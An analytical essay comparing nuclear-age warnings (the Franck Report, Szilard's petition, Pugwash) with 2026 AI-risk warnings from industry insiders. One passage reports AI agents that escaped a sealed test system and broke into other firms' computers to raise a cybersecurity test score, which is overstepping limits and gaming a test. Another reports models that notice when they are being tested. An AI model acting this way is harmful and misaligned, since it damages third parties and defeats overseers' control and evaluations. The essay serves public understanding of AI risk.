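# Nuclear-War Warnings and AI-Risk Warnings: How Far the Historical Comparison Holds

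## The two debates and what is being compared

From 1945 to the late 1980s, scientists, writers, film-makers and campaigners tried to move the public by describing what a nuclear war would do. Since 2023 others, many of them employees of the companies developing the technology, have issued comparable warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI here means systems at or beyond the present frontier, including possible systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. People who give these warnings cite the nuclear scientists who saw a danger early and helped to win a treaty, while people who distrust them cite the decades of predicted doom that never came. Both accounts are accurate, so the comparison depends on which part of the nuclear history AI resembles.

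### What nuclear weapons changed

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. In August 1945 the United States dropped two of them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people. Air forces could already destroy cities. The historian Paul Boyer points out in *Fallout* (1998) that more civilians died in the firebombing of Tokyo on 10 March 1945 than at Hiroshima. The atomic bomb allowed one aircraft to do what had taken hundreds over Tokyo. The hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei, followed in the 1950s and was about a thousand times as powerful as the 1945 weapons. Long-range missiles then cut the time an attack would take from hours to minutes, leaving governments very little time to judge whether a warning was real. Both superpowers came to rely on deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by making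 retaliation certain and terrible enough.

Public fear of all this came in surges. Boyer, who was ten when he read the Hiroshima headline aloud to his parents, counts three.

| Years | What set off the alarm | What closed the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1949 | The atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which President Truman announced on 6 August 1945 | The first Soviet atomic bomb, in 1949, and the arms race that followed |
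| 1954–1963 | American hydrogen-bomb tests in the Pacific, after which the public learned of fallout | The 1963 treaty that moved American, Soviet and British tests underground |
| 1980–1987 | Stalled arms talks, belligerent statements from President Reagan's administration and official plans to evacuate cities | Reagan's promise of a missile shield, then better relations with Moscow |

Fallout is radioactive material from a nuclear explosion that settles back to the ground, often far away. The alarm of the 1980s produced the Freeze, an American campaign for a mutual halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The dates are approximate. According to Boyer, nuclear fear was declining sharply by the mid-1980s, but ending the period in 1987 includes the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles.

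Public concern about nuclear war collapsed between 1963 and the late 1970s, even though the weapons were becoming more dangerous. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 treaty than in the five years before it, some with weapons fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and both sides kept improving their missiles. People did have some reason to think war less likely, because relations between the superpowers had eased.

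### What people fear from advanced AI

A nuclear explosion is one thing, and everybody can picture it. The fears about AI are several, and they work in different ways.

Misuse is the most familiar kind of AI risk. A person, group or government sets out to do harm, and an AI system makes it easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. In remarks that appear in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthropic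 acknowledged that such work can serve vaccine research as well as a weapon. This dual use is much of what makes misuse hard to prevent.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers train their systems rather than writing out the behaviour line by line, so they need a way to make a trained system pursue the goals they intended. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and they have not solved it. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The worry is greatest for superintelligence, hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual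 task, because people would be trying to correct a system that could outthink them.

Bengio's team, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Seven months later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a sealed-off test system onto the internet and broken into the computers of at least two other firms, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This was a failure of containment but fell short of loss of control, since OpenAI was still able to pause its model training afterwards, and did so. People disagree about what the incident means for the future. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction.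 Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents of a kind that better security practice might address. He declined to predict the future and granted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

The remaining fear is that companies and governments competing to build the strongest system may leave themselves no time to make it safe. A developer that stops alone loses customers, and if it thinks itself more careful than its rivals, it also gives the lead to somebody it trusts less. Each therefore continues, even where all of them would prefer to slow down together. Marks gave both reasons, commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, when he explained why companies keep building a technology that they think could cause human extinction. A race does harm indirectly, by reducing the testing and research that would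 make misuse and loss of control less likely.

The warnings also differ in the scale of harm they concern. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins the lives of very large numbers of people. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An engineered epidemic could easily be a catastrophe without coming close to ending the species, so a reader can accept a warning about catastrophic risk without accepting one about existential risk.

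### From one sentence to the alarm of autumn 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside two other dangers to whole societies, pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

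The sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contains no mechanism, date, probability or policy. The organisers wanted it short. On the statement's web page, they explain that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to make it common knowledge how many experts share that concern. Strictly read, the sentence compares priorities, so a person could think nuclear war much more likely than extinction from AI and still sign. The press release's headline went further and put the AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the trade publication TechTarget reported that the statement "bluntly equates" the dangers. Some of the later dispute over the nuclear comparison is about the headline rather than the statement.

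The main public events, from just before the statement to late 2026, run as follows.

- March 2023: An open letter asked for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- November 2023: Governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, which led to the series of international reports that Bengio chairs.
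- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents and the break-ins that followed.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the number of signatures a few days later as 1,324. They asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, made clear, and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.
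- Early September 2026: The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and two colleagues who stayed there endorsed parts of it.
- Mid-September 2026: The subject reached local television. A San Diego station carried Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, on the claim that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. By then several company executives had endorsed slowing development for safety's sake.
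- November 2026: *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), drawing on safety tests, incident statistics and expert assessments, concluded that real-world pressures from the risks of frontier AI were increasing.

Many informed people remain unpersuaded by the extinction arguments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the arguments "don't really hold water" and that AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruitment.

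The AI debate's events came in an odd order compared with those in the nuclear table. The alarm of 1945 began with the destruction of a city, whereas the AI debate's founding sentence came three years before the break-ins that now contribute to it. Those break-ins damaged computer systems and killed nobody.

### Four things the comparison can mean

Someone who calls AI "like nuclear weapons" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

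The claim may be about destructive power. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the consequences of the two technologies, not their physics. Both carry a risk of irreversible catastrophic failures, and both have peaceful and harmful uses. The paper also names a difference that makes AI the harder case, which is that fission needs rare materials and large plants, while an AI model spreads easily once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are in circulation.

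The claim may also be about rivalry, with the United States and China, or OpenAI and Anthropic, compared to the United States and the Soviet Union. This comparison is loose because a warhead has one use while AI has thousands, most of them commercial. A government therefore cannot give up AI the way it can give up a class of missile.

A third group has institutions in mind. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich replies that history offers lessons but no blueprints, and that governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to found the agency. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its framework for military AI, but concedes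 that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly.

Finally, the claim may be that the two cases pose a similar problem of warning the public. A few people with technical knowledge warn of a catastrophe that has not happened. They cannot demonstrate it without causing it, and they have to persuade people who are busy with other things. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had something close to this in mind in 2023 when he called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the bomb. The rest of this report is about this similarity between the warnings. Scholars have written much less about it than about the other claims. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) sorts 43 works into four problem areas, and none of the four is persuading the public.

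Even if AI never becomes as destructive as a hydrogen bomb, people who warn about it can face problems similar to those of people who warned about nuclear war. They would still have to ask whether fear makes people act or avoid thinking about the danger, and whether a vivid warning slows a race to build the technology or speeds it up. But the history of nuclear warnings cannot show that the AI warnings are true, because people can spread a false alarm by the same means as a sound one.

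Even within the narrower comparison, one early difference is how specifically people can describe the danger. On 8 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the *Milwaukee Journal* printed a map of Milwaukee with rings showing the pattern of destruction in Hiroshima. Nobody can draw an equivalent map for AI, and Coxon admitted in a September 2026 post quoted by ABC News that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

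### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy has three steps.

1. In a known case (the source), some feature produced a result.
2. A new case (the target) has the same feature.
3. The target will therefore probably show the same result.

Suppose a flood brought down a bridge because its piers stood on loose gravel. If a second bridge downstream also stands on loose gravel, an engineer has good reason to expect trouble there in the next flood, even if that bridge is longer, newer and a different colour. The argument fails if the second bridge stands on bedrock, even if the two bridges look alike.

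Every supposed lesson should therefore be tested by asking whether AI shares the feature that produced the nuclear result. This test rules out many quick objections and endorsements. For example, AI is software and plutonium is a metal. That difference matters a great deal to an inspector who has to count something, but it may not affect whether frightened people write to their representatives. The analogy also requires being right both about what caused the nuclear result and about whether AI shares that cause. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of each should be only about 49 per cent sure that the analogy holds, if the two judgements are independent.

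The cause is usually harder to establish, because the nuclear age happened only once. Comparing the surges of alarm with the quiet periods between them helps somewhat. For instance, weapons grew more numerous and more accurate during the quiet years, so the size of the arsenals cannot by itself have caused the alarm.

Public alarm about the bomb began suddenly in August 1945, when a government announced a weapon it had already used on a city. AI has had no such event, so public alarm about it may not arrive as suddenly. On the evening of 6 August, the radio commentator H. V. Kaltenborn told Americans to assume that an improved version of the weapon would one day be turned on them, and the next morning the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* imagined an earth left to the ants. Boyer observes that this vision of annihilation came years before any arsenal could have carried it out. Much of the fear was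 therefore extrapolation, as it is in AI warnings. But earlier extrapolation had not caused comparable public alarm, even though H. G. Wells predicted atomic bombs in 1914 and scientists and science-fiction writers discussed atomic energy in the late 1930s.

On this evidence, the analogy gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people suddenly recognize the danger, and somewhat more reason to expect that people will heed warnings after an incident. The events of summer and autumn 2026 fit that pattern, but the break-ins, the employees' statement and the resignation all came within about seven weeks, so it is hard to know which had the most effect.

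## Scientists who warn about what they helped to build

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His authority came from having helped to build the technology, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb had the same kind of authority in 1945. The argument for listening to such people has two premises.

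1. The people who build a dangerous technology know its dangers better than anyone else.
2. Speaking against their own work costs them something, so they are unlikely to do it unless they mean it.
3. They therefore deserve belief when they warn about it.

The first premise is about the builders' knowledge and the second is about their sincerity. Even if both are true, the conclusion follows only if the builders' knowledge covers what they are warning about. A physicist may know exactly how large an explosion will be but be no better than a layperson at predicting how Moscow will respond to it.

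### What the builders knew

By the middle of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its share of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and its scientists had time to think about what would come next. On 11 June, five weeks before the first test, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate it to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and then offer to give it up under international supervision. They argued on diplomatic grounds that a country that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without notice would find it very hard to convince others that it wanted the weapon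 abolished.

The committee recorded many predictions that can be checked against later events. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It also correctly predicted that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium would prevent other nations from catching up.

The Franck committee was less accurate about the weapon itself. Its original text predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years. The first test, in July 1945, was already about that size, and by 1954 the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb roughly 750 times as powerful. An edited text that circulated later, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), describes the 20,000-ton bomb as already possible, which makes the committee look better informed than it was. The committee was further off on public opinion.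 It doubted that Americans would support being the first to use such an indiscriminate weapon, but a Gallup poll in August 1945 found 85 per cent in favour of the bombings.

Four of the most senior scientists who helped build the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, sat on a panel that considered the Franck Report and rejected it. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) records that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". These four knew the bomb at least as well as Franck did. The two groups disagreed about what would make Japan surrender and what would make the Soviet Union cooperate, which nuclear physics could not settle. Franck's committee indirectly acknowledged this when it wrote that the project's scientists did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy.

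The builders split again over the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet test of 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that by then ran the American programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash effort to build one. Eight of them met that October, with Oppenheimer as chairman, and all eight advised against it. Six thought the United States should never make such a weapon, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to link an American renunciation to a pledge by other countries. Edward Teller, who had been pressing for a hydrogen bomb since the war, lobbied for it together with Lawrence, and President Truman decided in their favour on 31 January 1950. Nobody yet had a design that would work, but Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951, which resolved the advisers' technical doubts in less than two years. The advisers' hope that American restraint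 would influence other countries may also have been mistaken. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken such restraint for a trick or for weakness.

Leading AI scientists are similarly split, so trusting the people who built the technology does not settle whether to believe the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural-network research that present systems are built on. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Bengio, who has spent his career mainly in universities, gives similar warnings. LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, dismisses the fears of extinction.

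Company employees work with models the public has not seen. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives this as the reason for taking their warnings seriously, but concedes that warnings so vague are "impossible to validate or appraise". Insiders learn some of what they report by doing the job. One example, which outsiders with access could check, is Coxon's statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models now know when people are testing them and think about it, and that people who work with the models experience this daily.

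Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Franck's committee could estimate the size of an explosion from the mass of the material and the share of it that would fission, but Hubinger's figure isn't based on any comparable calculation. Although he knows a great deal that is relevant, the figure also depends on how governments, rivals and future systems will behave. On those questions, his position is closer to Franck's when Franck was judging what Americans would approve.

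So the first premise holds best for claims about what the technology can do now, and it is weaker for predictions of what people will do about it. Still, both cases give some reason not to discount the builders altogether, because when these experts were wrong about the technology, they had underestimated it. Hinton had thought general AI was decades away and then shortened his estimate, and Franck's committee expected its bomb ten years later than it came.

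### What it cost them to speak

Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later helped persuade the American government to start its bomb project. In July 1945 he tried to stop the bomb from being used. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks on Japan unless the United States had first published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, Truman was to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard's first draft had opposed any use at all. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed with him, including the physicist Eugene Wigner, the director of the biology division, research assistants, a technician and a woman whose job title was "computer".

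The petition never reached the president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, Compton gave it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols gave it to Groves, who held on to it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, officers stopped people from circulating it, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the weapon, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to collect signatures, saying that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Teller later told an interviewer that he was ashamed to have given way.

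Groves had meanwhile looked for evidence to use against Szilard. He wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser about a meeting with Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). He found nothing, and Szilard fared fairly well. The junior signers of Szilard's petition had less protection. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of them continued in weapons work after the war, some because they could not get a security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to. Government files also contain two lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text with the signers' job titles, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is a reasonable inference.

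The closest nuclear counterpart to Coxon is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany would not have a bomb. Security officers suspected him of spying. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and he did not publish his full account until 1985.

Oppenheimer suffered the most severe consequences, and for advice he had given in private. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, citing his old communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a hearing the following spring, Teller testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June 1954 the commission agreed, four to one. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022, long after his death.

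Nothing comparable has happened to AI researchers, but Coxon's resignation did cost him money. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before they own their shares outright, and he told Axios that he had left after four. He holds shares in OpenAI, so he still has a financial stake in the industry. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they are under, but never called it fake.

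Three colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic: Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". They gave up no shares to do it. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had very little to gain from the head of the relevant team saying this.

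The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to read as a sacrifice. The programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the letter appeared, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic's staff, and their chief executive, Dario Amodei, was near the top of the list. In June, as Axios reported, Anthropic had become the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, so its employees were agreeing with their boss. The 267 people who signed anonymously, nearly a quarter of the total, may have thought that signing would harm them in some way, although some may just have disliked publicity.

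The signers of the frontier lab employees' letter did not all agree on how dangerous AI development is. The letter's text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives no probability of disaster. Seventy signers added comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not believe the present pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. It is therefore a mistake to cite the letter as a prediction of extinction by more than 1,100 experts.

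A warning can be weak evidence of danger even when the person giving it quits a job to do so. Suppose that in a given year one employee in 1,000 would quit with a public warning if the danger were small, and three in 1,000 if it were large. (These numbers are invented.) An industry with 5,000 such employees would then produce about five resignations if the danger were small and fifteen if it were large. At least one is almost certain either way, so the public would learn almost nothing from hearing about one. It would learn more from the number of resignations and from how the people who resign differ from those who stay.

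The size of a warning's audience does not show whether the warning is true. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. He attributes the difference mostly to timing. Between those posts and Coxon's, Americans had turned against data centres, and once a claim starts to spread, whether true or false, people find it more plausible because they keep meeting it.

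Making a personal sacrifice to give a warning is evidence of sincerity, and that evidence is strong for both Szilard and Coxon. But sincerity doesn't show who is right, since Teller was also sincere and he wanted the hydrogen bomb.

### Whether alarm pays

Critics of the AI companies reverse the second premise, arguing that the companies lose nothing by warning and gain a good deal. First, they say, warnings are good publicity, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. Second, they argue that alarm leads to rules that protect large companies. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. If the law requires safety tests costing $20 million for each new model, a company that spends billions will barely notice, while a start-up with $30 million in the bank may have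 to close.

There is some truth in this. When Fortune reported Coxon's resignation, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A few days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, according to Willison, Amodei warned about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and in the same statement called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a cheap way for rivals to catch up. A crackdown may be good safety policy, but a company that cared only about its lead would also want one. A slowdown that binds every company equally also keeps the leaders ahead.

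Several facts count against marketing as a general explanation for the warnings. Coxon anticipated the charge, writing that the fears were not a "marketing stunt", and then told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from Anthropic's valuation. He also said that executives choose sensible phrasing for the press and express more fear in private, whereas in a publicity campaign they would normally express more fear in public. Marks wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. Bengio has no AI company's sales to promote.

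Frightening a government may not be good for business either. In the summer of 2026, American officials used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and they forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan describes. The companies' own warnings may not have caused this, but a company that tells the government its product is dangerous can hardly expect only the rules it wants.

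The charge of self-interest is strongest against specific requests from executives, and each request should be examined separately to see who would bear the burden. The charge is a much weaker reason to think the danger isn't real, because people can profit from fear of a real danger, as fire-alarm sellers do.

Atomic scientists faced less of this suspicion because they had so little to sell. They did have interests, and Teller and Lawrence got a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, out of the push for the hydrogen bomb. But most of the people who stood to gain were those who wanted to build more weapons. In AI, the same companies build the systems and warn about them, so every warning from inside raises the question of whether it serves a financial interest.

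| | Atomic scientists, 1945–1954 | AI company employees, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A state at war, then in an arms race | Private companies in competition |
| Financial stake | A salary | Often shares, which rise and fall with the company |
| What a warner risked | Prosecution for revealing secrets, loss of clearance and career | Unvested shares, standing with the employer |
| How a warning travelled | Secret papers through the chain of command, until August 1945 | A public post, within hours |
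| Who owned the technology | The government | The companies |

The financial stakes for employees have become very large. Fortune (2026) reported that when SpaceX went public, thousands of current and former employees became millionaires and about 400 held stakes worth more than $100 million, and it expected the AI boom to do the same for thousands more. Money on that scale can bias people in either direction. It gives an employee a reason to talk the technology up, and a much stronger reason to keep quiet about anything that would lead a government to stop it. This makes AI researchers' statements harder to take at face value than Szilard's, but the researchers are freer to speak than he was, because the military cannot classify a post on X.

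### How the atomic scientists won a vote

The public heard none of the scientists' warnings before Hiroshima, and most of the people who had built the bomb were not trying to give any. The science writer Daniel Garisto notes that, with exceptions such as Szilard, they supported the bombings at first and felt remorse only afterwards. They entered politics in response to a bill.

In October 1945 the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have left the armed forces with a large say over atomic research and set long prison terms for scientists who disclosed secrets. Its sponsor in the House allowed one day of public hearings. Szilard and others called this an abuse and went to Washington. By the end of October, Garisto writes, scientists at the project's four main sites had arranged for delegates to visit senators three times a week.

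Local groups joined in November to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. It began with a small office and one secretary. By 1948 it had almost 2,500 members, according to FAS's *Our History*. In Chicago, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, helped to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, chaired by Albert Einstein, followed in 1946 to raise money for public education. Its members' frightening articles and broadcasts became the movement's best-known work.

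The scientists also had allies who represented far more voters than they did. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and a large association of trade unions. Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another that put atomic energy under civilian control, and Truman signed it into law on 1 August 1946.

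The Franck Report became public as part of this campaign. Rabinowitch asked for its release in January 1946, and the *Bulletin* printed it in May, nine months after the bombings it was written to help prevent. An officer who handled the request thought the scientists wanted to show that they had seen the political problems before the bombs fell. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that military censors had made eight changes before publication, several of them purely political. They had inked out one whole sentence, in which the committee feared that other countries would come to regard the United States as a "nascent Germany" (a probable reading, since one word is hard to make out).

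The scientists won only a partial victory. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that late amendments added heavy punishments for passing on nuclear secrets. From the Eisenhower years onwards, the military had custody of nearly all the weapons anyway. The scientists did not achieve their larger aim of international control. They had won on a domestic matter they knew well, namely how research works and what secrecy does to it. Their own working lives also depended on the outcome, which complicates the picture of them as disinterested experts but probably made them better lobbyists.

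The historian Jessica Wang, whose book is the subject of Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, argues that the Federation succeeded because its members organised support in public and asserted their right as experts to a hearing. As the Cold War hardened, investigators examined scientists' friendships and politics, and the State Department refused some of them visas. Scientists' organisations stopped campaigning publicly and began to negotiate in private for more modest goals. This seemed prudent and at first appeared to work, but in Wang's view they gave up any significant influence over security policy. The Oppenheimer hearing then showed that scientists who advised the government privately were not safe either.

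This part of the nuclear story is the most directly useful to AI researchers. A scientist inside a company or a government committee can feel influential for years while depending entirely on the goodwill of people who want something else. The 1945 scientists had influence when large organisations outside science took up their cause. Signing a statement takes a few minutes, but the scientists needed most of a year and constant visits to Washington to get half of what they wanted.

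### Talking across the divide

When the danger comes from a race, warning one's own government is not enough, because the rival's scientists have to warn theirs too. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that asked governments to recognise that a world war could no longer serve their purposes. Einstein had signed it a week before he died. The eleven signatories included Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist, and Leopold Infeld, who worked in Poland, so that neither bloc could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. They said they were speaking as human beings, not as members of any nation. Most of them had not built the bomb, and the appeal relied instead on their scientific fame and their willingness to sign together despite political divisions.

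The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists. Twenty-two of them met in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the meetings have continued under the village's name. Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos, ran them for years. People attended as individuals, so they could try out an idea without committing a government to it, then take it to someone in power at home.

In September 1962, for example, American and Soviet participants in Pugwash proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests without the need for foreign inspectors. Within three months the proposal had reached Nikita Khrushchev, who raised it with President Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Some Americans thought Pugwash naive because its Soviet members could not disagree freely with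 their own government. Others valued talking to those members because they had access to the Soviet leadership.

AI scientists have deliberately copied the model. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western and Chinese researchers, including Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants compared their task with the scientific contacts of the Cold War and proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed "Pacing the Frontier", gave the reasoning behind such contacts in his comment: coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies can all see that the others want to slow down.

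The comparison holds fairly well here, with one reservation. Pugwash linked scientists to governments that owned every weapon under discussion. The AI dialogues consist largely of academics, while the strongest systems belong to companies whose executives answer to shareholders, so an agreement between Bengio and Yao is less directly connected to the people who control the technology.

### Who should decide

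On 25 October 1945 Oppenheimer met Truman at the White House and told him that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman took it badly and later called him a crybaby in a letter. In the version that the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* made famous, Truman replies that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Whatever his exact words, Truman was claiming that the decision, and the authority to make it, had been his.

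Torenberg (2026), in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, uses the scene against Anthropic, which had been refusing to give the American military unrestricted use of its models. Torenberg works for a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he is not neutral, but his thought experiment is good. In it, a private corporation has built the atomic bomb in 1945. Its chief executive telephones Truman to say that the board is uncomfortable about bombing cities. The company will sell him a bomb with a switch that disarms it near populated areas, and will keep its own arsenal without the switch. Few people would want to live under that arrangement, however thoughtful the board. Torenberg argues that if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic's leaders believe, somebody has to explain why they should hold it on their own terms when an elected government should not.

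This is a strong objection to builders who keep control, but it does not apply to builders who warn. Franck's committee asked that the country's "highest political leadership" weigh the use of the bomb, and Szilard's petition left the decision to the president in its first paragraph. Neither the committee nor Szilard claimed a veto. The failure in 1945 was that Truman, who had learned the details of the project only when he became president that April, never saw the petition. An elected leader who hears only what the head of the programme passes on is deciding without part of the case, and Congress and the voters knew nothing.

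Most of those who warn about AI also want to hand decisions about its development to others. Coxon argued that private companies should not make these decisions alone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, commenting on the July letter, wanted democratic processes to set the pace of development, and added that this requires the public and policymakers to know what the companies are training and using internally. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

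Truman's answer is also harder to give today. He could tell Oppenheimer that the decision was his because the government owned the bomb, the factories and the laboratory. No president owns Claude or GPT-6, and unless a government acts, the companies will keep setting the pace. Some who signed the July letter are uneasy about the remedy. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature a conflicted endorsement because he is wary of what any government might do with technology this powerful. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be a bad one and would probably leave AI under the control of very few people.

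## How a warning can feed a race or a call for shared control

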